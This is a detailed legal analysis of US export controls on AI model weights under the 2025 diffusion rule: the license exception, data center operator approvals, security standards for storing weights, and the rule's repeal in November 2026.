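As the previous section explained, § 734.9(l) referred exporters of foreign-made weights to the review policy for chips in § 742.6(b)(10). But the relevant part of (b)(10) applied only to items listed in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which did not include 4E091. Paragraph (b)(14) covered all applications for 4E091 items, with no exception for those produced abroad. Exporters should not have had to work out that (b)(14) applied, but they could have done so without the preamble.

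### BIS's case for presuming denial

BIS based the presumption of denial mainly on the difficulty of containing weights after even one diversion. It concluded that it had to examine every application to make sure the end user posed no risk of diversion and had adequate security. It wrote that the presumption would ensure a "consistent level of scrutiny".

A presumption of denial matters when the evidence is inconclusive, because BIS then refuses the license. It is not needed for scrutiny alone, since BIS can examine an application just as closely under case-by-case review. A good argument for applying the presumption to weights is that an applicant who is wrongly refused loses time and business but can apply again, while revoking a wrongly granted license cannot undo a leak.

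This argument is weaker as a defense of the headquarters test. A leak from a German company would be just as permanent as one from a Polish company, and the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of how well the company guards its computers. Germany and Poland also apply the same European Union regulation on dual-use exports, though each country enforces it separately. This weakens another defense BIS could offer, that it chose the listed destinations partly for their governments' measures against diversion. BIS did not explain why Polish companies posed a greater risk.

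An applicant from outside the list could try to overcome the presumption. BIS wrote that it would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the capability of the model, and the security requirements the recipient had agreed to. A Polish hospital that wanted one model for a locked-down server would presumably have had a better chance than a trading company with unknown customers. It is impossible to say how much better, because BIS stopped the rule before any exporter had to apply.

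### Objections to the country division

The reported objections were mostly about chips. According to Morrison Foerster's 2025 alert, chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared it would limit access to chips they needed. ArentFox Schiff reported that American technology companies warned the rule would disrupt their business. Industry and US partners and allies were protesting the rule when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster. None of these accounts includes an objection specifically about weights.

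Companies in Warsaw and Mumbai were already buying advanced chips, but few could have expected to buy the weights of a leading closed model. BIS noted that developers kept these weights closely held. ECCN 4E091 probably covered no released model in January 2025, and foreign customers could still use American models through an API.

BIS divided countries more harshly for weights than for chips. ArentFox Schiff complained that every country in the middle group had the same chip quota, "be it India or the Solomon Islands". For weights, BIS applied the same presumption of denial to Switzerland, a middle-group country, as to Iran.

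If a government outside the list gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting chips, BIS could add the country to paragraph (b) of supplement no. 5 and raise its chip quota by up to 100%. India, for example, could have doubled its quota this way, but its companies would still have faced a presumption of denial for weights, because that presumption depended only on paragraph (a).

The rule would have most affected organizations that needed to run a model on their own computers. A bank in Warsaw might be unwilling to send its customers' data to an outside provider, and a ministry in Delhi might worry that an American company could cut off its access. An API does not solve either problem. Both could have used a published model, but they would have been limited to whatever developers had chosen to publish. They could also have asked an American company to run its model in a local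 data center, which would have kept the data in the country but left the company in control of the weights.

Developers outside the list had a stronger complaint, because the presumption could apply to weights they had made themselves. The Abu Dhabi developer, for example, could expect a refusal if it applied for a license to sell a copy to another Emirati company. BIS's argument about leaks applies to those weights as much as to American ones, but an American developer could have sold its model to another American company without a license.

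## Sending weights to data centers abroad without a license

License Exception AIA, in § 740.27, set three conditions for sending controlled weights abroad without a license:

- The recipient, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in a listed destination.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and Country Group D:5.
- The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748, which set standards for buildings, computer systems and staff.

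Supplement no. 10 contained guidelines for validated end users (VEUs), the data center operators that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips. A facility that stored weights had to comply with the three paragraphs, but its operator did not need VEU status.

The exception also covered chips, but only for recipients located in a listed destination. An American company could therefore have used it to send weights to its data center in Brazil, but not the chips to run them.

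BIS required less paperwork for weights than for chips. Before a first shipment of chips, the exporter had to get a signed certification from their new owner and, for large orders, send it to BIS. Neither step applied to weights. BIS wrote in the preamble that exporters had to "ensure" that the recipient had the security measures, but it did not specify what evidence they needed. Exporters had to keep records of their use of the exception, but they did not have to tell BIS when they sent weights abroad. BIS may have relied on developers to be careful with their most valuable asset. Still, it is surprising that BIS asked for less evidence about weights when it thought a single leak could be irreversible.

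The headquarters condition was also loosely worded. A recipient met it if either its own headquarters or its parent's was in a listed destination, so on a literal reading the Chinese-owned company in Toronto from the earlier table qualified. For chips, BIS excluded companies whose ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations, but that exclusion did not cover weights. A general restriction in § 740.2 on license exceptions left the same gap.

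The preamble applied the exclusion to weights, so BIS surely meant to exclude the Toronto company. But the preamble also excluded any company with its own headquarters outside the listed destinations, which would rule out a German company's separately headquartered subsidiary in Mumbai, even though the regulation expressly allowed such a subsidiary. An exporter could be confident that a recipient qualified only if both the recipient and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in listed destinations.

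### Did the security condition apply in allied countries?

It is not entirely clear whether an American developer could have used the exception to send a controlled model to ordinary commercial servers at its own office in Paris.

Parts of the preamble suggest that a company could send weights to a listed destination without meeting the security condition. BIS wrote in its summary of the exception that AIA authorized exports of weights to entities in the listed destinations, and "also" to companies from those destinations located elsewhere. The summary did not mention security. BIS had earlier described the storage conditions as a safeguard for places with "heightened risks of diversion", which is unlikely to include a city like Paris. Paragraph 8 of the VEU guidelines, a parallel rule on storage, is most naturally read as applying the security condition only outside the listed destinations.

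The text of the regulation suggests the opposite. Its opening authorization, for recipients in listed destinations, covered chips and related software and technology but not weights. A separate line on weights referred exporters to "additional requirements" in paragraph (a)(3), which contained the security condition. Nothing else in § 740.27 authorized an export of weights. Paragraph (a)(3) said that the exception "also authorizes" these exports, which implies another authorization for weights, but the word "also" may be left over from an earlier draft.

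Parts of the preamble also support the stricter reading. One page before its summary, BIS wrote that exporters could not use the exception for weights without the security measures. It also wanted the most advanced American models stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions", with no exemption for allies. Perkins Coie told its clients that the facility requirement applied to all controlled weights sent under the exception.

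The presumption of approval that BIS described in the preamble is further evidence. If companies from listed destinations could have received weights at home without secure storage, they would not have needed licenses there. The presumption would then have mainly helped companies from elsewhere with offices in those countries, and BIS was trying to keep those companies out. The presumption makes more sense if companies like the one in Paris sometimes had to apply.

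The stricter reading is therefore the better one, so the Paris office would have needed either a secure facility or a license. BIS never clarified the point. It amended § 740.27 the day after publishing the diffusion rule, but only for chips. On 7 August 2026, the wording on weights still appeared in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online version of the federal regulations.

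BIS delayed compliance with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 until 15 January 2026, eight months after the date for most of the rule. The exception required a facility that met those paragraphs but gave no date of its own, so it was unclear whether the delay applied to it too. If it did, exporters could have sent weights to less secure facilities before that date.

### Universal and national VEU status

BIS added a VEU program for data centers in October 2024, alongside its existing program for companies in China and India. It had not publicly named any data center VEUs at that time, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024). In the diffusion rule, BIS divided the data center program into universal and national status.

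A company could apply for universal status if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed destination. One approval let the company build data centers anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. The company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site, and it could place only a limited share of its computing power abroad. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days.

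National status was also open to companies from most other countries, but not from Macau or Country Group D:5. Each approval covered one country and came with a chip quota. Applicants normally had to list their current and potential customers. They also had to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

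The rule was inconsistent about what the operator's government had to do. The guidelines, as AGORA reproduces them, required a national VEU's government to have an arrangement with the United States. Section 748.15 provided only that officials might seek government assurances before granting VEU status.

The owner of the chips applied for either status, and any separate operator needed its own approval. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application. According to BIS, an approved company got easier access to "items required to operate a data center".

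### Whether VEU approval could cover weights

Those items were mostly chips, but § 748.15 did not limit approval to them. Under paragraph (c)(2), which BIS left unchanged in the diffusion rule, an eligible item had to be on the Commerce Control List, need a license for the destination, fall outside the "600 series" of military items, and be "necessary for a data center".

Controlled weights met every condition except perhaps the last. They were technology rather than equipment, but the October 2024 version of the section, in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, stated that "items" included software and technology. BIS had also approved technology for several of the older VEUs in China.

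Model weights are hard to describe as "necessary" to a data center. Section 748.15 described a data center as a facility housing networked servers, storage devices and other equipment, and such a facility works without any particular AI model. An operator could have stretched the wording to argue that a data center built to serve one model is useless without that model's weights, but BIS wrote the condition before 4E091 existed.

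Approval for chips would not have automatically covered weights. Applicants had to list the items they wanted by ECCN, and BIS published each VEU's eligible items the same way. An operator would have had to ask for 4E091 and persuade BIS to approve it. BIS described AIA as the only license exception for weights, but that does not quite rule out approval through VEU status, which was a separate kind of authorization.

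For most operators, the answer would have made little difference. A company that qualified for universal status could already receive weights under AIA if its storage was secure enough. Paragraph 8 of the guidelines would have barred a company from outside the listed destinations from keeping weights in its own data center at home. The question mattered mainly in unusual cases, such as an Emirati company with national status for a data center in France. Paragraph 8 allowed storage there, but the company could not use AIA because of where it was headquartered.

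### Training and fine-tuning by approved operators

Paragraph 7 prohibited a VEU, its parents and its subsidiaries from training a 4E091 model outside the listed destinations without BIS's permission. The ban covered training "in whole or in part", so splitting a training run between Virginia and Brazil would not have avoided it.

VEUs also needed permission to rent out computers for training a 4E091 model if the customer was headquartered outside the listed destinations. As worded, this applied wherever the computers were, so a provider with VEU status for its data centers abroad would apparently have needed BIS's permission even to rent a cluster in Virginia to an Indian developer. In red flag 28, BIS only advised other providers to ask about exports.

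Paragraph 7 was looser in one respect than the rules for chips sent under AIA. It referred only to the customer's headquarters, while the certification for chips also covered the parent's. Paragraph 7 therefore did not cover a customer based in Paris with an Emirati parent.

A VEU could fine-tune a controlled model abroad with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25.

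This allowance applied only to models that were already controlled, so the rule could restrict fine-tuning more for a model just below the threshold than for one above it. Suppose a VEU took an unpublished model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it in Brazil with another 2 × 10^25. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, so unless an exclusion applied, the VEU would have done part of a 4E091 model's training in Brazil. Read literally, paragraph 7 prohibited this, although it allowed two and a half times as much fine-tuning of the larger model. BIS probably did not intend that result.

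A VEU needed controlled weights to run a controlled model in its own data center, but the guidelines' permission for inference and API access did not give it a right to receive those weights.

### Where approved operators could keep weights

Paragraph 8 allowed a VEU to store controlled weights in, or transfer them to, a facility in a listed destination. The VEU could also use a facility anywhere else except Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, if the facility met the security standards and the company that owned or operated it, or that company's ultimate parent, was headquartered in a listed destination.

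This limit on VEUs did not replace the need for an export authorization. A VEU that wanted to move weights from the United States to Brazil still needed AIA or a license.

The words "owned or operated" allowed an outside company to own or run the data center. An American cloud company could have kept weights in a data center that it ran for an Emirati investor who owned it. The wording also allowed an American company to own the data center and an Emirati company to run it. That seems less safe, because the operator's staff would work with the computers every day. If those staff could obtain the weights, their employer might itself have counted as a recipient and needed a license.

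### Three companies abroad

Suppose an American cloud company has a data center in Brazil, a French company has one in Singapore, and an Emirati company has one in Abu Dhabi. All three facilities meet the security standards. The American and French companies have universal VEU status, and the Emirati company has national status.

| Without a separate license or special permission from BIS | American company in Brazil | French company in Singapore | Emirati company in Abu Dhabi |
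|---|---|---|---|
| Receive large numbers of advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run published models for customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Receive controlled weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Train a new 4E091 model there | No | No | No |

The American company could have sent its best model to Brazil under AIA and sold access to Brazilian customers. If a Brazilian bank wanted a version fine-tuned on its own records, the company could have made one within the 25% limit and run it for the bank. But it could not have given the bank a copy of the weights under the exception, because the bank's headquarters were in Brazil. To do that, the company would have had to apply for a license and overcome the presumption of denial.

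The French company could have received an American developer's weights in Singapore under the same exception with or without VEU status, but having that status reduced its choice of storage. Section 740.27 set conditions on the company that obtained the weights and on the facility's security, but not on who owned the facility. Without VEU status, the French company could arguably have rented space in a secure data center that a Singaporean company owned and ran, as long as that company did not obtain the weights itself. Once the French company became a VEU to get more chips, paragraph 8 barred it from storing the weights there.

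The Emirati company was eligible for national status because the United Arab Emirates was in Country Groups B, D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). It could have filled its data center with advanced chips up to its quota, trained models below the threshold and rented computers to customers. But the location of its headquarters disqualified it from AIA, its VEU approval covered chips, not weights, and paragraph 8 did not allow it to store controlled weights in an Abu Dhabi facility that it both owned and ran. A license application would have faced the same presumption of denial as the Brazilian bank's.

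Better security would not have helped the company. As a VEU, it had to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 anyway, so its data center could have been as secure as the American company's in Brazil.

A reasonable argument for treating the two differently is that locks, guards and network controls protect weights from thieves but do much less to stop the data center's owner from copying the weights or handing them to its government. BIS may have thought companies from listed destinations were less likely to do either.

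But before approving the Emirati company, US officials would have examined its ownership, its customers and any ties to Chinese military or intelligence organizations. A French company could have received weights under AIA without BIS examining it. If BIS was worried about the recipient's intentions, its own vetting was better evidence than the location of a headquarters, but the rule did not take that vetting into account when an approved Emirati operator wanted weights.

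In July 2026, BIS again eased access to chips but not weights, this time for the Emirates. It approved Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies to receive advanced chips without a license. The approvals did not cover 4E091, which was still on the control list although BIS was not enforcing it. According to Morgan Lewis, the two AI companies' approvals were to expire in April 2027 unless they "become US companies" or BIS gave further notice. BIS did not define the phrase. If becoming a US company meant moving headquarters to the United States, the move would also have met AIA's headquarters condition for receiving weights.

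## The security a storage facility had to meet

Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 applied to facilities that stored weights under License Exception AIA and to data centers run by VEUs. BIS drew these paragraphs largely from standards and advice that US agencies had already published. Paragraph 14 covered buildings and computer systems, paragraph 15 covered risks specific to AI, and paragraph 18 covered staff.

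### Buildings and computer systems

Most of paragraph 14 came from NIST 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security controls. The controls cover matters such as who can log in, what the system records and how staff respond to a break-in. BIS required the controls for FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the program the US government uses to approve cloud services. It added nine more, including round-the-clock guards at entrances and tests in which people try to get past the building's physical security.

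Operators had to give weights the top rating, "high", for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They therefore had to guard against theft, tampering (such as planting a hidden flaw in the model) and losing access to the file. Guarding against loss can make theft easier, because a backup kept in case of fire gives thieves another copy to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), describes 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, including finding a less secure copy.

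The same rating applied to a developer's secret training techniques, which 4E091 did not control. A secure facility does less to protect these than it does to protect model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a technique is not a single file and that someone can pass it on in a short conversation.

For the building, the guidelines in AGORA list parts of a Defense Department construction standard and a ban on windows in the server area. The operator also needed either guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. A network connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes, so the guards and alarms would have been little use without login controls and encryption to keep an intruder from reading anything before help arrived.

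Paragraph 14 also required procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, presumably by a local government or an armed group. It did not mention the seizure of weights, although a government that took over a data center would also get the weights unless the operator could erase them or withhold the encryption keys. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil. BIS nevertheless set the same security conditions for every country where it allowed storage.

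Once a year, an outside assessor had to confirm that the facility complied with the NIST controls, and the operator had to make the result available to BIS. The assessor had to be FedRAMP-accredited and to have previously certified a cloud provider at the High level. An exporter could therefore ask to see the result before sending weights. But BIS did not require an outside check of the output limits in paragraph 15 or the extra staff vetting in paragraph 18.

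### Dedicated devices and limits on output

In paragraph 15, BIS required operators to follow all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guidance sheet from the National Security Agency, along with related recommendations from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operators also had to keep logs of how people used their systems, including any fine-tuning services.

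Three further rules applied only to weights covered by 4E091. First, operators had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used or kept data on. This ruled out the common cloud computing practice of having several customers share a machine. Read literally, the rule might also have caused trouble for a company that served a model to customers, because their questions and documents would pass through the same servers. BIS presumably did not intend that, since the same paragraph allowed interfaces for running and fine-tuning models.

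Second, the operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, such as a chatbot service or an engineer's remote login. For each one, the operator had to work out how fast the interface needed to send data out, monitor the flow and block anything faster. Because weights are so large, an intruder who can send data out only slowly may need months to steal a whole model, and someone may notice before then.

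The operator chose the rate, and BIS set no maximum. Under the third rule, if the weights could leave through the interface in six months or less at that rate, the interface had to be a "narrow, well-defined API", such as one for inference or fine-tuning. The operator also had to secure it against model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's weights by querying it.

A narrow interface is hard to design because code that looks harmless can expose the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight on request, which an attacker can run repeatedly until it has returned every weight. A fine-tuning service has a similar weakness if users can choose any formula for scoring the model's errors, because a skilled engineer can choose formulas that reveal the weights.

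### Working out the six-month test

The rate at which an interface needed a narrow API was

threshold rate = size of the weights ÷ six months

Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for one terabyte (10^12 bytes) the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so this is about 16,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, a service reaches the threshold when about 320 people are receiving answers at once. Any popular chatbot would have exceeded it and needed the narrow API, which chatbot services more or less have already.

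Some services send much more data per token. If an interface returns the model's probability for every possible next token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at two bytes per probability comes to 200 kilobytes for each token generated. A single user would then reach the threshold at about one token every three seconds.

The test would have affected engineers and researchers more. An engineer with an ordinary remote connection to the server could copy the whole file in minutes. To comply, the operator had to slow the connection to below 63 kilobytes a second or replace it with an API that allowed only certain operations.

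BIS did not specify which version of the weights to measure. RAND advises assuming that an attacker will take only a copy quantized to 4 bits per weight. It adds that part of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, and therefore suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The table applies these assumptions to a one-terabyte model with 16-bit weights.

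| What the thief needs | Size | Threshold rate | Text tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1 TB | 63 KB/s | 16,000 |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 16 KB/s | 4,000 |
| A tenth of the full size | 100 GB | 6.3 KB/s | 1,600 |

An operator that measured the size of the full file could have given its engineers an unrestricted connection at 50 kilobytes a second. Transferring a 4-bit copy out over that connection would have taken about two months.

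BIS also applied the test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces, each limited to 60 kilobytes a second, would all have passed, but an attacker who controlled all ten could have taken a terabyte in less than three weeks.

RAND's own examples are far stricter. For interfaces that let staff run any code on the weights, it suggests a combined limit of less than 1% of the weights' size a year. At its next security level, it suggests that hardware should limit all continuous connections combined to about 5% a year. An interface just under BIS's threshold could send out almost 200% a year. The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, because an operator had to show that the interface needed its rate and could not simply choose the highest one that passed the test. But the operator made that judgment itself, and no outside assessor had to review it.

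The rules did not explain how a company could move weights out of a facility on purpose. A connection fast enough to send a model from Brazil to Singapore would fail the six-month test, and an interface for exporting the entire file would not be a narrow API. Yet BIS expected such transfers, since paragraph 8 limited where VEUs could send weights. RAND handles this with a separate procedure that requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy.

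### Staff vetting

Under paragraph 18, an operator needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who was on a US sanctions list, had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or had worked for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country could have access after further checks on whether they still had ties or obligations there.

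These rules depended on a person's employment history rather than nationality. Paragraph 18 placed no special restriction on a Chinese citizen who had worked only for American companies, but it might have excluded a Canadian who had once taught at a public school in Shanghai, as a former government employee.

The specific exclusions covered unescorted access to the data center, which most naturally means physical access. An engineer who logged in remotely came under the general vetting plan, but BIS did not say whom that plan had to exclude. It is strange to be less strict about remote access to weights, because a thief with the right login can steal them without entering the building.

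The operator also had to run a program for detecting and managing insider threats, based on a CISA guide. RAND recommends the same guide, but also recommends screening people with access to the weights every six months and allowing no more than 20 people to make copies. BIS set no maximum number. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

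### Which attackers the conditions would have stopped

RAND based its recommendations partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
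| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

BIS's conditions do not match any one level. They come closest to SL3, with one large piece of SL4.

| Measure | RAND level | Listed in the three paragraphs? |
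|---|---|---|
| Dedicated devices for weights | SL3 | Yes |
| Insider-threat program based on CISA's guide | SL3 | Yes |
| Limits on how many people have access | SL3 | No |
| Two layers of defense, each able to hold alone | SL3 | No |
| Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High | SL4 | Yes |
| Output limits built into hardware | SL4 | No |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | No |
| A completely isolated network | SL5 | No |

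Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the server cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the best next step for protecting weights, but in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. BIS therefore had a fair reason to leave it out of a rule with a January 2026 deadline.

A facility that met the conditions would probably have stopped opportunistic hackers and many criminal groups, and made theft difficult for a single dishonest employee. It would also have been a reasonable defense against the terrorist organization in BIS's example, but much less reliable against a foreign intelligence agency. According to RAND, the most capable states can carry out the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, and SL4 calls for four independent layers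 of defense because such attackers are likely to know of many unreported software flaws.

So the conditions were weakest against the governments that most worried BIS. BIS claimed only that the measures would "reduce the risk of diversion", which is worthwhile. But a facility that an intelligence agency could probably get into was not safe enough by BIS's own argument about the damage from a single leak.

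Some of RAND's experts would disagree with this assessment. A few thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, stricter conditions would have cost more without keeping out the most capable attackers.

A developer that kept its weights in the United States and was not a VEU also did not have to meet any of these conditions, because export rules apply only when something is exported. A foreign agency could have tried to steal a less secure copy in California instead of the guarded one in Brazil. RAND's measures, by contrast, apply to every copy a company holds.

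### How much companies would have had to change

In 2024, many organizations already had many of the measures at RAND's lower levels, but those at the higher levels were further from normal practice. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging and studying models gave researchers full access to the weights, which none of its recommended interfaces would allow. Those tools would generally have failed BIS's six-month test too, unless they ran over a very slow connection.

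Large cloud companies with FedRAMP High approval were already closer to meeting paragraph 14. Operators that had never worked for the US government had less reason to have sought that approval. Dedicated machines also differed from standard cloud service, and RAND suspected that its SL4 rules on isolating weights would require a specialized provider.

By 2026, developers' ambitions for security had moved beyond BIS's conditions, at least on paper. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements for AI data centers. It calls for standards that are specific to AI, allow people to work productively and can be updated. BIS's conditions were harder to update. They named particular documents, including version 1.0 of CISA's security goals, and BIS would have had to amend the regulation to add a new measure such as confidential computing.

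### The cost and the one-year deadline

BIS did not estimate the cost of meeting these requirements, such as the cost of guards, dedicated servers, assessors or rebuilt software. In the rule's section on regulatory burdens, it estimated the paperwork at about 800 additional submissions, with those involving a license exception taking an average of an hour and a half each. Because BIS did not have to seek comments before issuing the rule, it also did not have to analyze the effect on small companies.

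The output limits would probably have been the most disputed requirement. Some of RAND's experts called such limits an extremely useful defense that would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously harm that work. BIS's version partly addressed the concern about legitimate work, because the operator chose a rate that suited each interface and could keep a fast interface if it was narrow enough. That would have helped a chatbot service much more than a researcher who needed to examine the weights in ways no one had planned for.

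Operators had one year from the rule's publication to comply. Before the rule existed, RAND had treated "a few years" as a short time to climb several security levels, and advised companies with so little time to start on the slowest measures early. By that standard, one year was very little for an operator starting near SL1, but more realistic for a cloud company that already met FedRAMP High.

BIS's general reason for delaying compliance was to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it, but it did not explain why it chose a year for the security conditions. In BIS's defense, the deadline did not force anyone to build a secure facility, because a developer that was not ready could have kept its weights in the United States and served foreign customers through an API. That service might have been slower, and some customers would have wanted the model hosted closer to them.

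## How the control ended and what law applies to weights now

No facility ever had to meet the January 2026 deadline for secure storage, because BIS had given up on the diffusion rule eight months earlier. These were the main dates for an exporter of weights:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The diffusion rule took effect |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it |
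| 15 May 2025 | Compliance date for most of the rule, including the license requirement for weights |
| 15 January 2026 | Compliance date for the security paragraphs on storage |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS repealed the rule and removed ECCN 4E091 |

BIS issued the repeal in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50, Federal Register document number 2026-23529). An investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), gives the page citation. BIS put the text on public display on 16 November, three days before it took effect, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. A search for "AI" will miss most of the text, because an executive order now has agencies write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead.

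### Eighteen months without enforcement

The May 2025 announcement did not change the regulations, because BIS has to publish another rule to remove an entry from the control list. Until it did, the Code of Federal Regulations still required a license to send controlled weights out of the country.

If a developer had sent a hospital in Warsaw the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in March 2026, without applying for a license, it would have violated the regulations as written unless an exclusion applied. The developer's defense would have been that BIS had publicly told its officials not to apply the rule. That defense is strong because an agency can't easily punish a company for relying on the agency's own announcement.

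BIS's statement that it would not use the rule gave developers weaker protection than a repeal would have. BIS could have changed its mind, and the general federal time limit for civil penalties is five years, long enough for a later administration to reexamine a transfer. A cautious developer had no good way to remove the doubt, because applying for a license would have meant asking BIS to decide under that same rule.

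The repeal may not by itself make earlier violations lawful, because a repeal normally applies only from its effective date. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the repeal that it had never enforced the diffusion rule, and it seems unlikely to start with transfers that no longer need a license.

Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity since May 2025 about the parts of the diffusion rule that "codified or reinforced previous BIS guidance", which created a practical problem for chip exporters. If those parts only wrote down BIS's existing interpretation of the law, dropping the rule did not obviously change the law. The headquarters test for chips may be an example, since BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that it still applied.

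No earlier entry had named model weights, so exporters had no older requirement to follow instead. They only had to decide whether to comply with a requirement that BIS had disowned.

### Why the government withdrew the rule

BIS gave two main reasons in May 2025 for ending the rule: it would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement but, according to Morrison Foerster, had not fully worked out what it would be.

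The companies that objected were mainly concerned about chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, said in January 2025 that the rule would hold back innovation and economic growth worldwide. The next month, Microsoft objected to the limits on how much computing power American companies could install in second-tier countries, including Poland and Switzerland. Partner governments were also worried about the quotas, which limited how many chips their own companies could buy.

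Anthropic, which owned the kind of weights that 4E091 covered, broadly supported the diffusion rule. The changes it proposed in April 2025 were about chips. It wanted more generous access for second-tier countries with good safeguards, and tighter limits on small orders that needed no license.

Nobody in these accounts argued that a developer should be free to send the weights of its best models to a company in Poland or India. ArentFox Schiff came closest to objecting to the weights control when it warned about red flag 28, but its concern was the burden on cloud companies.

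The government's diplomatic reason for ending the rule applies better to the weights control than its concern about burdening companies. The weights control put little burden on companies, at least at first, but the rule treated middle-group countries more harshly for weights than for chips.

BIS could have answered most of the complaints by repealing the chip quotas and keeping 4E091. It did not explain in its May 2025 announcement why it wanted to drop both. One possible reason is that 4E091 relied on other parts of the diffusion rule, including the list of 18 partners and the security standards for storage, so keeping it would have meant keeping much of the structure the new administration disliked.

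The timing of the formal repeal also had more to do with chips. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions that Congress would scrutinize the administration's handling of it.

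The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The release covers only remote access to chips and servers, and neither it nor the rule's summary mentions weights. The summary lists the repeal last, after three sets of chip measures, and explains it only as formalizing the May 2025 announcement.

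### What BIS removed and what it kept

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including 4E091 and "a number of license exceptions". BIS describes the repeal as covering the worldwide license requirement and the diffusion rule's other regulatory changes. For weights, those changes were

- the license requirement and review policy in § 742.6,
- License Exception AIA, which let companies from listed destinations receive weights without a license,
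- the foreign direct product rule in § 734.9(l), which covered weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips,
- red flag 28, and
- the limits on where validated end users could train controlled models and store their weights.

Each of these provisions depended on 4E091 to identify the weights it covered, so removing the entry was enough to end their effect on weights, whatever happened to the rest of their wording. The validated end user program for data centers is a partial exception to the repeal because it predates the diffusion rule. An operator's approval to receive chips did not depend on the entry for weights.

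Morrison Foerster names two chip measures that BIS kept: License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps companies that make advanced chips abroad, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips, § 734.9(h).

The second affects the developer in Oslo from the earlier example. Its Taiwanese-made chips are still subject to US export law, but since the repeal, training on those chips no longer makes the weights subject to it too. The developer can now sell its model to a Swiss company without asking BIS, provided nothing else makes the weights subject to the EAR.

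For chips, BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement with a narrower one. It restored the earlier requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US, or with a parent headquartered there, are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

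BIS had no earlier requirement for model weights that it could restore when the control ended. An exporter may now need a license to send a Singaporean company the chips for running a model, but normally doesn't need one to send the model's weights.

### What can still restrict a transfer

Although BIS deleted the entry for weights, unpublished weights made in the United States are still subject to the EAR, including when someone abroad sends a copy to a third country. An exporter now has to classify them like any other technology or software, by looking for another entry that fits.

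The weights of a general-purpose chatbot will usually be EAR99. But if a company trains a model on controlled design data for missile parts, and the model can reproduce that data, the weights could arguably count as the controlled technology in another form. The State Department's separate rules on military technical data might also apply. The number of training operations doesn't affect whether the weights are controlled under either set of rules.

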